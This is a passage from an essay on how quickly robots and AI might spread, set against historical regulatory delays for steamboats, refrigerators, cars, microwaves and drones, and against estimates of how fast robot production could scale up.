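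In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base part of their argument that AI will spread slowly on David's account. Fiszbein and colleagues' findings weaken that argument, particularly for software, which a firm can adopt without waiting for existing equipment to wear out.

### Refrigerators, washing machines and dishwashers

Household appliances allow a cleaner test because some spread through the same homes in the same years. In 1925, 24% of American homes with electricity had an electric washing machine and only 1% had an electric refrigerator. By 1940, refrigerators were more common. The economic historian Peter Scott tried to explain this reversal in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America* (2020).

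Price does not explain why washing machines spread more slowly than refrigerators. Even in 1940 the average washing machine cost less than half as much as the average refrigerator, and it was cheaper to run. Wiring does not explain the gap either, since both figures cover only wired homes. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation. Salesmen went from door to door offering to do a family's washing as a demonstration, and Maytag reckoned on one sale for every six. By January 1929 about 5.7 million homes, nearly a fifth of American households, had a washer. This was earlier than some popular adoption charts suggest, and it gave other families plenty of neighbours to learn from. Yet the washer's share of wired homes rose at a roughly steady rate throughout the period, without the take-off that an epidemic model predicts.

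Scott argues that washing machines spread slowly because they were not yet good enough. They took away most of the hard labour, but somebody had to stand beside the machine and feed each item through a powered wringer between stages, so washday still took most of the day. A refrigerator, by contrast, did the job of an icebox with less trouble and required almost no change of habit. For families who had been sending their laundry out, a washing machine brought the chore back into the house. Washing machines also had to compete with commercial laundries, which served about nine million families in 1928 and advertised as aggressively as the washer companies did.

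In probit terms, too many people valued the washer too little to buy one. Refrigerator ownership rose steeply with income, as expected when many people want something but only some can afford it. In large southern cities in the mid-1930s, 16% of families earning $750 to $1,000 had a refrigerator, compared with 68% of those earning $5,000 to $7,500. Washer ownership varied much less with income and more with home size and the cost of hired labour. Among New England families earning $3,000 to $3,500, 8% had a washer in the biggest cities, where homes were cramped, compared with 64% in small cities. In the South, low pay for black laundresses and a belief dating from slavery that washing was beneath white women kept sales so low that Maytag closed its Atlanta office in 1930.

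Washing machine manufacturers did little to speed adoption. A 1940 US government report found that they mostly assembled bought-in parts and had few ways to cut production costs, so they benefited little from the learning curve. Much of the retail price covered selling costs. Sears could offer an equivalent of a $155 branded machine for $89.50, mainly by taking a smaller retail margin. Two young inventors developed the fully automatic washer, which could run unattended, but they had to go to an aviation company for backing. It went on sale in 1937 at a very high price, and ownership rose rapidly once it became affordable in the 1950s.

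The dishwasher had the same problems as the washing machine, and it also replaced a job that people could already do at their sink. The shortage of hot water in early homes can explain its slow start, but its low value to users better explains why it continued to spread slowly for decades, since many owners still don't use theirs.

### Robots in buildings made for people

A general-purpose robot that can do many kinds of work in ordinary buildings would avoid some of these delays. Cars needed roads, fuel stations and repair shops. A robot that can use stairs, door handles and ordinary sockets needs far less new infrastructure, although it will still need somebody nearby who can repair it. The slow turnover of existing equipment may not delay the first purchases much either. Owners can keep a working press or forklift if the robot can operate it, and the wages it would save have not yet been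 spent, unlike the money factories had put into steam engines. Turnover would matter later, when regulators want safer robots to replace the first ones.

It is less clear how much reorganisation robots will require. A robot that takes a worker's place on the floor resembles the motor in the basement at Taftville, which was easy to install because nothing else had to change. Owners gained little from that swap because driving the machinery accounted for only about a twentieth of their costs. Labour is a much larger share in most workplaces, so a robot could pay for itself without any change to the building. Much of the delay David describes would then not apply, even if the biggest gains came only once factories were designed around robots.

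Price is still just as much of a barrier for robots. A robot has to cost less than the labour it replaces, so robots should spread first where wages are high, and a household or small firm may wait much longer than a large warehouse. Renting could shorten that wait. Coin-operated launderettes let people use automatic washers before they could afford one or had room for it, and a company could rent out robots by the hour in a similar way.

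The comparison with the washing machine suggests that the need for supervision is another obstacle. A robot that someone has to watch saves effort but not much time, so its sales might rise slowly for years no matter how cheap it became. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to hold AI back wherever mistakes could do serious harm, and for robots those concerns would probably delay permission to work unattended. If robots became reliable enough to be left alone, adoption could speed up abruptly, as it did for washing machines in the 1950s. A regulator who had tracked only sales would have little warning.

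## How long regulators have taken to respond

The earlier example allowed five years for a regulator to go from noticing a risk to having a rule obeyed. Actual responses to dangerous machines have taken from about four years for microwave ovens to more than four decades for cars. Slow diffusion has not reliably led to early rules. Cars took half a century to spread across the United States, and federal safety standards still came only after most families owned one.

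A regulatory response has up to five stages. Somebody has to notice the harm, and a legislature or agency has to agree to act. Officials then write the rule, and manufacturers and owners comply with it. If the rule covers only new machines, the old ones also have to wear out, which can take longer than the first four stages combined.

Liu divides the delay into three lags. Observational lag is the time until the deployment of machines and the effects of that deployment are reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that lost out. These lags often follow one another but don't have to, and help can be slow to arrive even when everyone can see what is happening.

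Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, where the observational lag could be long. Employment statistics record whether a warehouse worker has a job, but usually not whether a robot has taken over half of that worker's tasks. Robot density, the standard measure of automation, reached 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024. It doesn't distinguish a fixed welding arm from a machine running a general AI model. If firms report only a small share of their deployments, an agency can respond quickly to the ones it knows about and still be far behind.

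Physical injuries are usually easier to notice than changes in people's work. For steamboats, the long delays came afterwards.

### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The following year Philadelphia's city council set up an expert panel, which recommended boiler tests and a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. The city sent the recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several western states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state. Congress had held clear authority over interstate navigation since 1824, when the Supreme Court decided *Gibbons v. Ogden*.

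*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how Congress considered legislation after two boiler disasters. One bill failed after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824. Another failed in 1832, two years after about 60 people died near Memphis. Some members thought safety was none of the government's business. It was also hard to legislate because nobody understood why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded.

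The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists, to find out why steamboat boilers were exploding. The work took almost seven years. Researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing about 150 people.

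A U.S. act to protect the lives of steamboat passengers became law on 7 July 1838 and gave owners until 1 October to obtain a new licence. Compliance was therefore the quickest stage, but the act required little. Inspectors had to state whether they thought a boiler was sound, but the act did not tell them how to decide, and the boat's owner paid their five-dollar fee. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions or deaths.

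The U.S. Congress tried again in August 1852. This time inspectors had to fill each boiler with water every year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. The government took over paying for inspections, and inspectors could license engineers. In 1853 explosions per mile travelled were 77% below the level Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend, and by 1860 they were 42% below it. The law may not explain the whole reduction, because better water gauges and pumps were spreading at about the same time.

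By Liu's test, Congress had responded by 1838 at the latest, because it had changed an enforceable obligation. The federal inquiry of 1830 might also count as a formal review. But if a response means a rule that reduces the danger in practice, the response came in 1852, 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 1,560 deaths from explosions on the western rivers during those extra 14 years, from 1839 to 1852, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the previous 14. Langlois and colleagues emphasise that steamboats were becoming safer without effective regulation, and the average risk per mile did fall by about two-thirds between those periods. But deaths rose because traffic grew faster than the risk fell. The number of miles people travelled on these rivers each year rose from about a fifth of its 1857 peak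 in 1838 to almost three-quarters of it in 1852.

The death tolls are uncertain. The historian Louis Hunter estimated 3,270 deaths nationwide from 1816 to 1848, considerably more than the western figures suggest. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second law. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number probably includes deaths on other waters or from other kinds of accident.

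The 1838 law also tried to help victims by making an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The delay in helping victims is the nearest parallel to Liu's distributive lag, and it never really ended. Few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages, and Congress dropped the provision in 1852 at the owners' request.

### Refrigerator doors

The government wrote a workable rule for refrigerators fairly quickly, but children kept dying in them for decades. Older models had a latch that a child could not open from the inside. California made it illegal in 1951 to leave a discarded refrigerator where children could get at it, according to Kraus, in *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children*. From 1953 the state required people to remove the door or latch before throwing one away.

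By the end of 1951, 87% of American homes with electricity had a refrigerator, according to *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-56* (1957). The harm probably attracted attention late because much of the danger came from abandoned refrigerators, and there could not be many of those until the early models wore out.

In 1955 a House subcommittee asked the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, to work out a safety standard with refrigerator manufacturers. They soon agreed on most of it, but not on how hard a trapped child could push. According to the bureau's *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, researchers disguised a refrigerator-sized box as a red "Santa Claus chimney" and rewarded about 60 young children for pushing on its door as hard as they could. A significant share of them could not push with more than 10 pounds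 of force, and manufacturers had trouble designing a door that would open so easily. The manufacturers' trade association then provided $15,000 for a second study, in which 201 children tried out release devices in a dark playhouse.

The U.S. Congress' *Refrigerator Safety Act* (1956) became law that August, while the tests were still under way, and left the technical details to a later standard. That standard took effect on 30 October 1958, according to the CPSC, the US consumer safety agency. This was seven years after California's first law.

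But the act covered only newly made refrigerators, not those already in 45.5 million homes (96% of homes with electricity) at the end of 1956. *Death by Refrigeration*, a Utah newspaper item, reports that 1962 was the worst year on record for these deaths. By September 1963, a House subcommittee was reviewing the law's progress (House of Representatives, *Refrigerator safety devices*, 1963).

In California, the death rate peaked between 1966 and 1968 and then declined. Kraus suggests that the decline was slow to start because refrigerators built in the 1950s lasted about 15 years. Replacing old refrigerators with safe ones may even have increased deaths for a while, since the old ones could end up in yards or dumps. This fits the timing of the peak, because refrigerators bought in the post-war boom would have been wearing out in the 1960s.

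Nationally, 96 children died in refrigerators between 1973 and 1984, according to the CPSC, but only two died in the 25 years to 2022. The first four stages of the response took about seven years, and the last took at least 25 more.

### Cars

American manufacturers had been selling cars for about 70 years when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-56* shows that 73% of families already owned a car in 1956. The Act's first standards applied to cars built from January 1968. By then around 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

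Road deaths were a recognised national problem in the United States by 1924, when Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called a national conference on street and highway safety. Governments introduced speed limits, driving licences, traffic signals and better roads, but these measures treated crashes as the fault of drivers and roads and left the design of cars to manufacturers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked that assumption in 1965. In March 1966, General Motors admitted that it had hired investigators to look into Nader, and the publicity helped get a federal vehicle safety law passed that year.

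The earlier measures seem to have made driving much safer. Langlois and colleagues, who compare steamboats with cars, report that the death rate fell from 0.182 per million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 0.060 in 1957. Bernardi and colleagues would call this adaptation. The rate then fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, and by 39% over the next decade, after the standards took effect. Some of the 39% fall came from other changes, including the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour that Congress imposed in 1974.

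Cars are probably the strongest counterexample to the idea that slow spread produces timely rules. Regulators had decades to act but regulated things other than the car itself. Federal officials could have required seat belts or collapsible steering columns long before 1968 if they had seen the car as the problem. More time would not have helped much without that change in thinking.

### Aircraft and microwave ovens

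The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 put pilots and aircraft under a federal licensing system. It came eighteen years after a passenger first died in an aeroplane crash, in 1908, but still very early in the growth of air travel, when American airlines were carrying only a few thousand passengers a year. The aviation industry wanted the law because fatal crashes frightened off customers and investors, and firms hoped federal certificates would reassure them.

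The rule for microwave ovens came early by either measure. In 1967 General Electric disclosed that some of its colour televisions were giving off too much X-ray radiation. Congress responded in October 1968 with a law covering radiation from electronic products in general. Officials could then set a standard for microwave ovens without a new law. The standard applied to ovens made after 6 October 1971. It limited radiation leakage, measured five centimetres from the oven, to one milliwatt per square centimetre for a new oven and five for an oven in use.

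Only about 1 or 2% of American homes had a microwave oven in 1971, an estimate extrapolated from later growth in ownership. Nearly every microwave oven that American households have ever owned was therefore made under the standard. Replacing old units, the stage that took longest for refrigerators, was hardly necessary.

It is much harder to say how much harm the standard prevented. Nobody had established that leaking ovens were killing people, and after 1971 there were few unregulated ovens to compare with regulated ones. Officials who regulate this early may never be able to prove they were right to do so.

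### Small drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long experience regulating aircraft, but in 2012 Congress barred it from making new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby, including small drones. In January 2015 a hobbyist's drone crashed on the White House lawn. The FAA began requiring owners to register their drones that December. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it seven months later.

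Registration is of limited use if nobody can tell whose drone is overhead. The FAA's answer was Remote ID, a radio signal that works somewhat like a number plate and also gives the location of the operator or the take-off point. The response divides fairly neatly into stages:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| White House crash to a mandate from Congress | January 2015 to July 2016 | 1.5 years |
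| Mandate to final rule | July 2016 to January 2021 | 4.5 years |
| Final rule to full enforcement | January 2021 to March 2024 | 3.2 years |

Writing the Remote ID rule took about half of the nine years, even though the FAA already existed and Congress had told it to act. When the FAA announced the final rule in December 2020, Americans had registered more than 1.7 million drones. Unlike the refrigerator law, Remote ID also applied to drones already in use. Owners could attach a small broadcasting module to older drones, so the FAA did not have to wait for them to wear out.

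The FAA acted mostly on security worries and near misses, since small drones had killed few people, if any. The rule was early in that respect, but it was arguably late for anyone who wanted to identify a drone over an airport in 2018.

### Why some rules came early

| Machine | Clear sign of the risk | Federal rule applied | Years | Spread by then | Deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1816, first deadly explosion | 1838 (ineffective) | 22 | 21% of peak western river travel | Under 1,000 on western rivers from 1825 |
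| Steamboats | 1816, first deadly explosion | 1852 (effective) | 36 | 72% of peak western river travel | About 2,500 on western rivers from 1825 |
| Aircraft | 1908, first passenger death | 1926 | 18 | A few thousand airline passengers a year | No good count |
| Cars | 1924, national conference | 1968 | 44 | At least 73% of families | About 50,000 a year |
| Refrigerators | 1951, California law | 1958 | 7 | About 96% of homes with electricity | No good count |
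| Microwave ovens | 1967, X-rays from televisions | 1971 | 4 | About 1 or 2% of homes | None known |
| Small drones | 2015, White House crash | 2024 | 9 | Over 1.7 million registrations by 2020 | Few, if any |

The starting dates are judgements, and some of them greatly affect the measured response time. The response to cars would be 69 years long if counted from 1899, when the first American died after being hit by a car, but a little over two years if counted from Nader's book.

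Nearly all of these rules, including the late ones, followed a visible disaster or scandal, so such events do not explain why some rules came early. Disasters seem to have affected when legislators voted more than what they voted for. The House passed a bill within three months of the *Moselle* disaster, but the resulting law did not work.

Legal authority made more difference. An existing agency is an advantage only if it has authority over the new machine. Officials regulated microwave ovens quickly because Congress had already given them power over a whole class of products. Steamboat inspectors in Alabama had no power over a boat travelling between states, and the FAA had to wait for Congress to change its mind about hobbyists.

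Industry support helped too, though firms wanted different things. Aviation companies wanted public confidence. By 1852, western steamboat owners backed changes to the inspection system, partly because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. Refrigerator makers argued over how easily a door should open but also supplied devices and money for the tests. Carmakers had resisted federal standards, but after the Nader affair they were in a weak position to keep resisting.

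The effective rules also set standards that inspectors could measure. Boilers had to hold one and a half times their working pressure, and microwave ovens had to meet a limit on leakage. California's own refrigerator law later banned the sale of new models that needed more than 15 pounds of force to open from inside. The 1838 steamboat law had no such test, so its inspectors could approve almost anything.

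This could be a serious problem for regulating robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing safety tests are poorly suited to machines that act with a lot of autonomy and keep learning after they are sold. An inspector can measure how hard a robot arm hits something, but it is much less clear how to test whether a household robot will put a hot pan where a child can reach it. Until somebody works that out, a legislature that passes a robot law quickly could end up with something like the act of 1838.

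### A sample chosen by hindsight

There seems to be no systematic study of the whole response time, from the first warning to a rule that people obey, across a representative set of technologies. The six machines here were chosen with hindsight. All of them eventually got a well-known federal rule, so the sample leaves out risks that legislators never dealt with. It also leaves out scares that came to nothing, where waiting was the right decision. All six cases are American, so they are weak evidence about countries where governments write rules differently.

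In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office examined 58 standards that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had issued since 1981. They took more than seven years to develop on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. These figures are useful for estimating how long rules on robots might take, because OSHA is responsible for safety in most American warehouses and factories. But they cover only the standards that OSHA finished, and they exclude the time before the agency started work and the time employers then had to comply.

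### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's AI Act provides the best current measurement of how long it takes to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its most demanding duties, for "high-risk" systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that firms needed to comply were not ready. It published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline.

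According to Liu, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The time from proposal to application is therefore about six years and seven months for the listed uses, and seven years and three months for products. The amendment added 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

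The Commission proposed new rules for machinery on the same day as the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, five years and nine months after the proposal. Lawmakers had an easier job here because they were replacing a 2006 directive that manufacturers and inspectors already knew. But the regulation overlaps with the AI Act, and in 2025 Perlo and colleagues complained that the two laws created "confusing and tangled requirements" for robots. The 2026 amendment changed both laws.

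These times are minimums, since they start with a formal proposal rather than the first sign of a risk, and they end when a duty starts to apply rather than when firms obey it. Even so, the EU's rules may still come early in the technology's adoption. Liu notes that robots running general-purpose AI models are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use. If they stay rare until 2028, the timing of the EU's rules relative to adoption will be closer to that of the microwave standard than the car standards, even though the EU's rules took longer than the microwave or refrigerator rule.

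The effect of a slower regulatory response depends heavily on how fast the robots spread. Suppose a regulator sees a risk when adoption is at 1% of its eventual level and takes seven years to respond, instead of the five in the earlier example. If the robots need 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level, the rule arrives at 4.5% adoption instead of 2.9%, which is still early. If they need ten years, it arrives at 18% instead of 8%. If they need only five, it arrives at 83%.

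## How fast robots could be produced

Robots can't spread faster than factories can make them. Even if a company demonstrated a robot tomorrow that could do most manual jobs, and every employer wanted one, making enough of them would take time.

The most detailed estimate of this delay comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which Denain and Rivière (2026) wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. They assume that robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to be almost unlimited, and that human engineers and workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

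### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable figure here, because output started from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, which firms buy to inspect and guard sites. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics charges.

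Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year. The firm counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. At that rate, output would double in roughly eight months.

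Other counts for the first half differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two counts, 19,100 worldwide and over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 worldwide, and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report over 40,000 from China. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but with output doubling every eight months, that difference equals less than nine months of growth.

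Few of these machines do a worker's job. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. According to Counterpoint Research, 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, and most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public places. The figures are therefore better evidence of how fast factories can make humanoids than of how many employers want them.

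Industrial robots already do useful work, but the number in use would take about eight years to double at the current rate. *Press Releases* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The number in use rose by 9% to 5 million. China installed 295,000 in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

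### Wartime factories

Denain and Rivière estimated how far a surge in demand could speed up production by looking at how wars affected the output of other complicated goods. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand surged. The last column below shows the later factor divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
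|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2x |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7x |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2x |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock of that size would make it double every five to eight months. For mature machines such as drones and vacuum cleaners, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

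The range leaves out synthetic rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Drones are the only robots in the table, and their output accelerated least, even though production for the war in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than a tank. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

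Suppose demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year. Denain and Rivière then checked whether factories and suppliers could keep up, and got lower numbers.

### Buildings and gearboxes

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with unlimited money. In most Western countries it would take more than two years, although a manufacturer there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. A surge in demand would mostly raise prices until new production lines were running.

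Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These are modest numbers for a national economy. The estimate of floor space is less certain than the estimate of labour, because it is based on a factory where the American firm Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year but hopes to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume the factory will reach 60% of that target, which is at least 12 times what it makes now.

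Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The shortage is in precision gearboxes, called reducers, which lower an electric motor's speed and increase its turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often for the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any.

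Humanoid makers were shipping robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If output keeps doubling every eight months, it will reach the limit set by gearbox supply in about two years unless gearbox makers expand. Gearbox production should be easier to expand than chip production, since gearboxes need only micrometre tolerances and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. More dexterous hands would require more gearboxes. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and the number of gearboxes per robot could triple if other manufacturers copied it.

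Considering both factories and gearboxes, Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates all depend on the surge in demand. IDC's ordinary market forecast for 2030 is just over 510,000 humanoids.

Drone production would face far fewer obstacles, because manufacturers can expand without special factories and propellers are easier to make than gearboxes. Denain and Rivière think production of 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030. Even without a surge, output would rise almost tenfold in nine years at its current growth rate. The US government took that long to bring a radio identification rule for drones into force.

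### Robots and workers

A regulator needs to know how many robots are in use, which depends on all past production, as well as how many are made each year. The table below assumes that factories had made 200,000 humanoids by the end of 2027, that they make another 200,000 in 2028 while new plants are being built, that output then grows steadily for two years, and that no robot wears out. For comparison, the world has roughly 3.6 billion workers.

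| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Humanoids in use | Workers per humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 2,100 |
| 3 million | 2.5 million | 1,500 |
| 5 million | 3.4 million | 1,100 |
| 10 million | 5.4 million | 670 |
| 15 million | 7.3 million | 500 |

Even at the highest of these outputs, humanoids would still be rare three years after demand took off. A robot that worked around the clock could cover the hours of about four people, but at 10 million a year, robots would still replace well under 1% of the world's labour. They would be spread unevenly between countries, however. If the United States bought a quarter of those 5.4 million robots, it would have about one for every 125 workers.

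Going from 10 million robots a year to a billion is a hundredfold increase, which takes between six and seven doublings. If output doubled every year, it would pass a billion in 2037. If it doubled every 10 to 16 months, as Denain and Rivière estimate for mature machines after a shock, reaching a billion would take between five and a half and nine years from the end of 2030.

Suppose a regulator recognises the risk at the end of 2027, and humanoid output reaches 10 million in 2030 and then doubles every year. If the regulator needs five years to get a rule obeyed, there will be about 49 million humanoids by then, or one for every 74 workers. If it needs seven years, there will be about 220 million, more than four times as many, or one for every 16 workers. The pace of manufacturing alone would therefore give a regulator of ordinary speed enough time to act while robots were still fairly uncommon,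 but not much more.

### Converting the car industry

In a much faster estimate, the writer Benjamin Todd suggests that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years (Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*). He bases this on weight. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half of the capacity is lost in conversion, that is enough for about 840 million robots a year. Todd points out that American carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

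Floor space is probably a better measure than weight. Denain and Rivière found that car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot each year, and they expect about 0.09 humanoids from the same space. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Making a billion humanoids a year would also take 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. To reach that output in five years, reducer makers would have to double production every five and a half months. Better designs could change both numbers, but five years looks too short to reach a billion humanoids a year.

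Todd acknowledges that some component might hold production back. In Todd's slower scenario, manufacturers could not use car factories, and output would double every year, taking about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Output is now above 50,000, so about 14 doublings remain. Todd also guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical experience suggests.

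### Robots that build robots

Companies can expand their factories only as fast as they can find people to build and staff them. If robots did that work, they could build more robots, which could then build more themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates how quickly the number of robots would double if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies.

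One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares manufacturers' yearly output with the value of their factories. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more factories and machines, manufacturers would double their buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

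The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That estimate is too short, because today's price depends on using existing factory space, and building new factories quickly is expensive. Allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again get about a year. They give this method less weight, and elsewhere in the note they suggest the first doublings might take a few years. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

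They also expect robot production to grow faster as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of output, annual production would rise from 10 million robots to a billion in a little under five years, instead of almost seven at a constant growth rate.

The economics become more precise in Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces all workers with robots and computers and asks how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In simplified form, the equation is

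x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A·x is what the industries use up in making that output, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·B·x is the extra equipment every industry needs to grow at rate g. The equation balances at only one growth rate, with one mix of industries.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of a longer series on the same calculation, Binder puts that rate at 0.59 a year, so output doubles every 1.2 years. This estimate allows for poorer ores and construction delays but assumes factories run at emergency levels. The cost of robots has little effect on the result. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in just over two years at today's normal operating hours. If people consumed half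 of the output, it would double in about 20 months.

Today's economy could not grow like this right away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift towards machine tools and finds that energy production, the slowest-growing important sector, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. With factories running at full capacity, the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

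This is close to the result of the stock calculation. If output reaches 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles annually, about 20 million humanoids will be in use a year later, four years after the surge in demand. The agreement is only weak support, since Binder counts time only from when AI can do every job in industry.

### Repairs, materials and buyers

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. Economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and Binder accepts that they may be right.

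Raw materials seem unlikely to stop the early growth. Using Todd's figure of 80 kilograms per robot, a hundred million robots would weigh 8 million tonnes, about 6% of the weight of the cars made in one year. But Binder expects that an economy growing severalfold would run short of cheap oil. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

A shortage of one specialised part is a more serious possibility. A reader of the first instalment argued that chip production might not be able to double every year, however much was spent on it. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted not having studied them in detail and said the model's broad sectors might hide a bottleneck. Similarly, the model cannot show a shortage of gearboxes, because it represents robot manufacturing as a blend of the machinery,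 electronics, car and electrical equipment industries.

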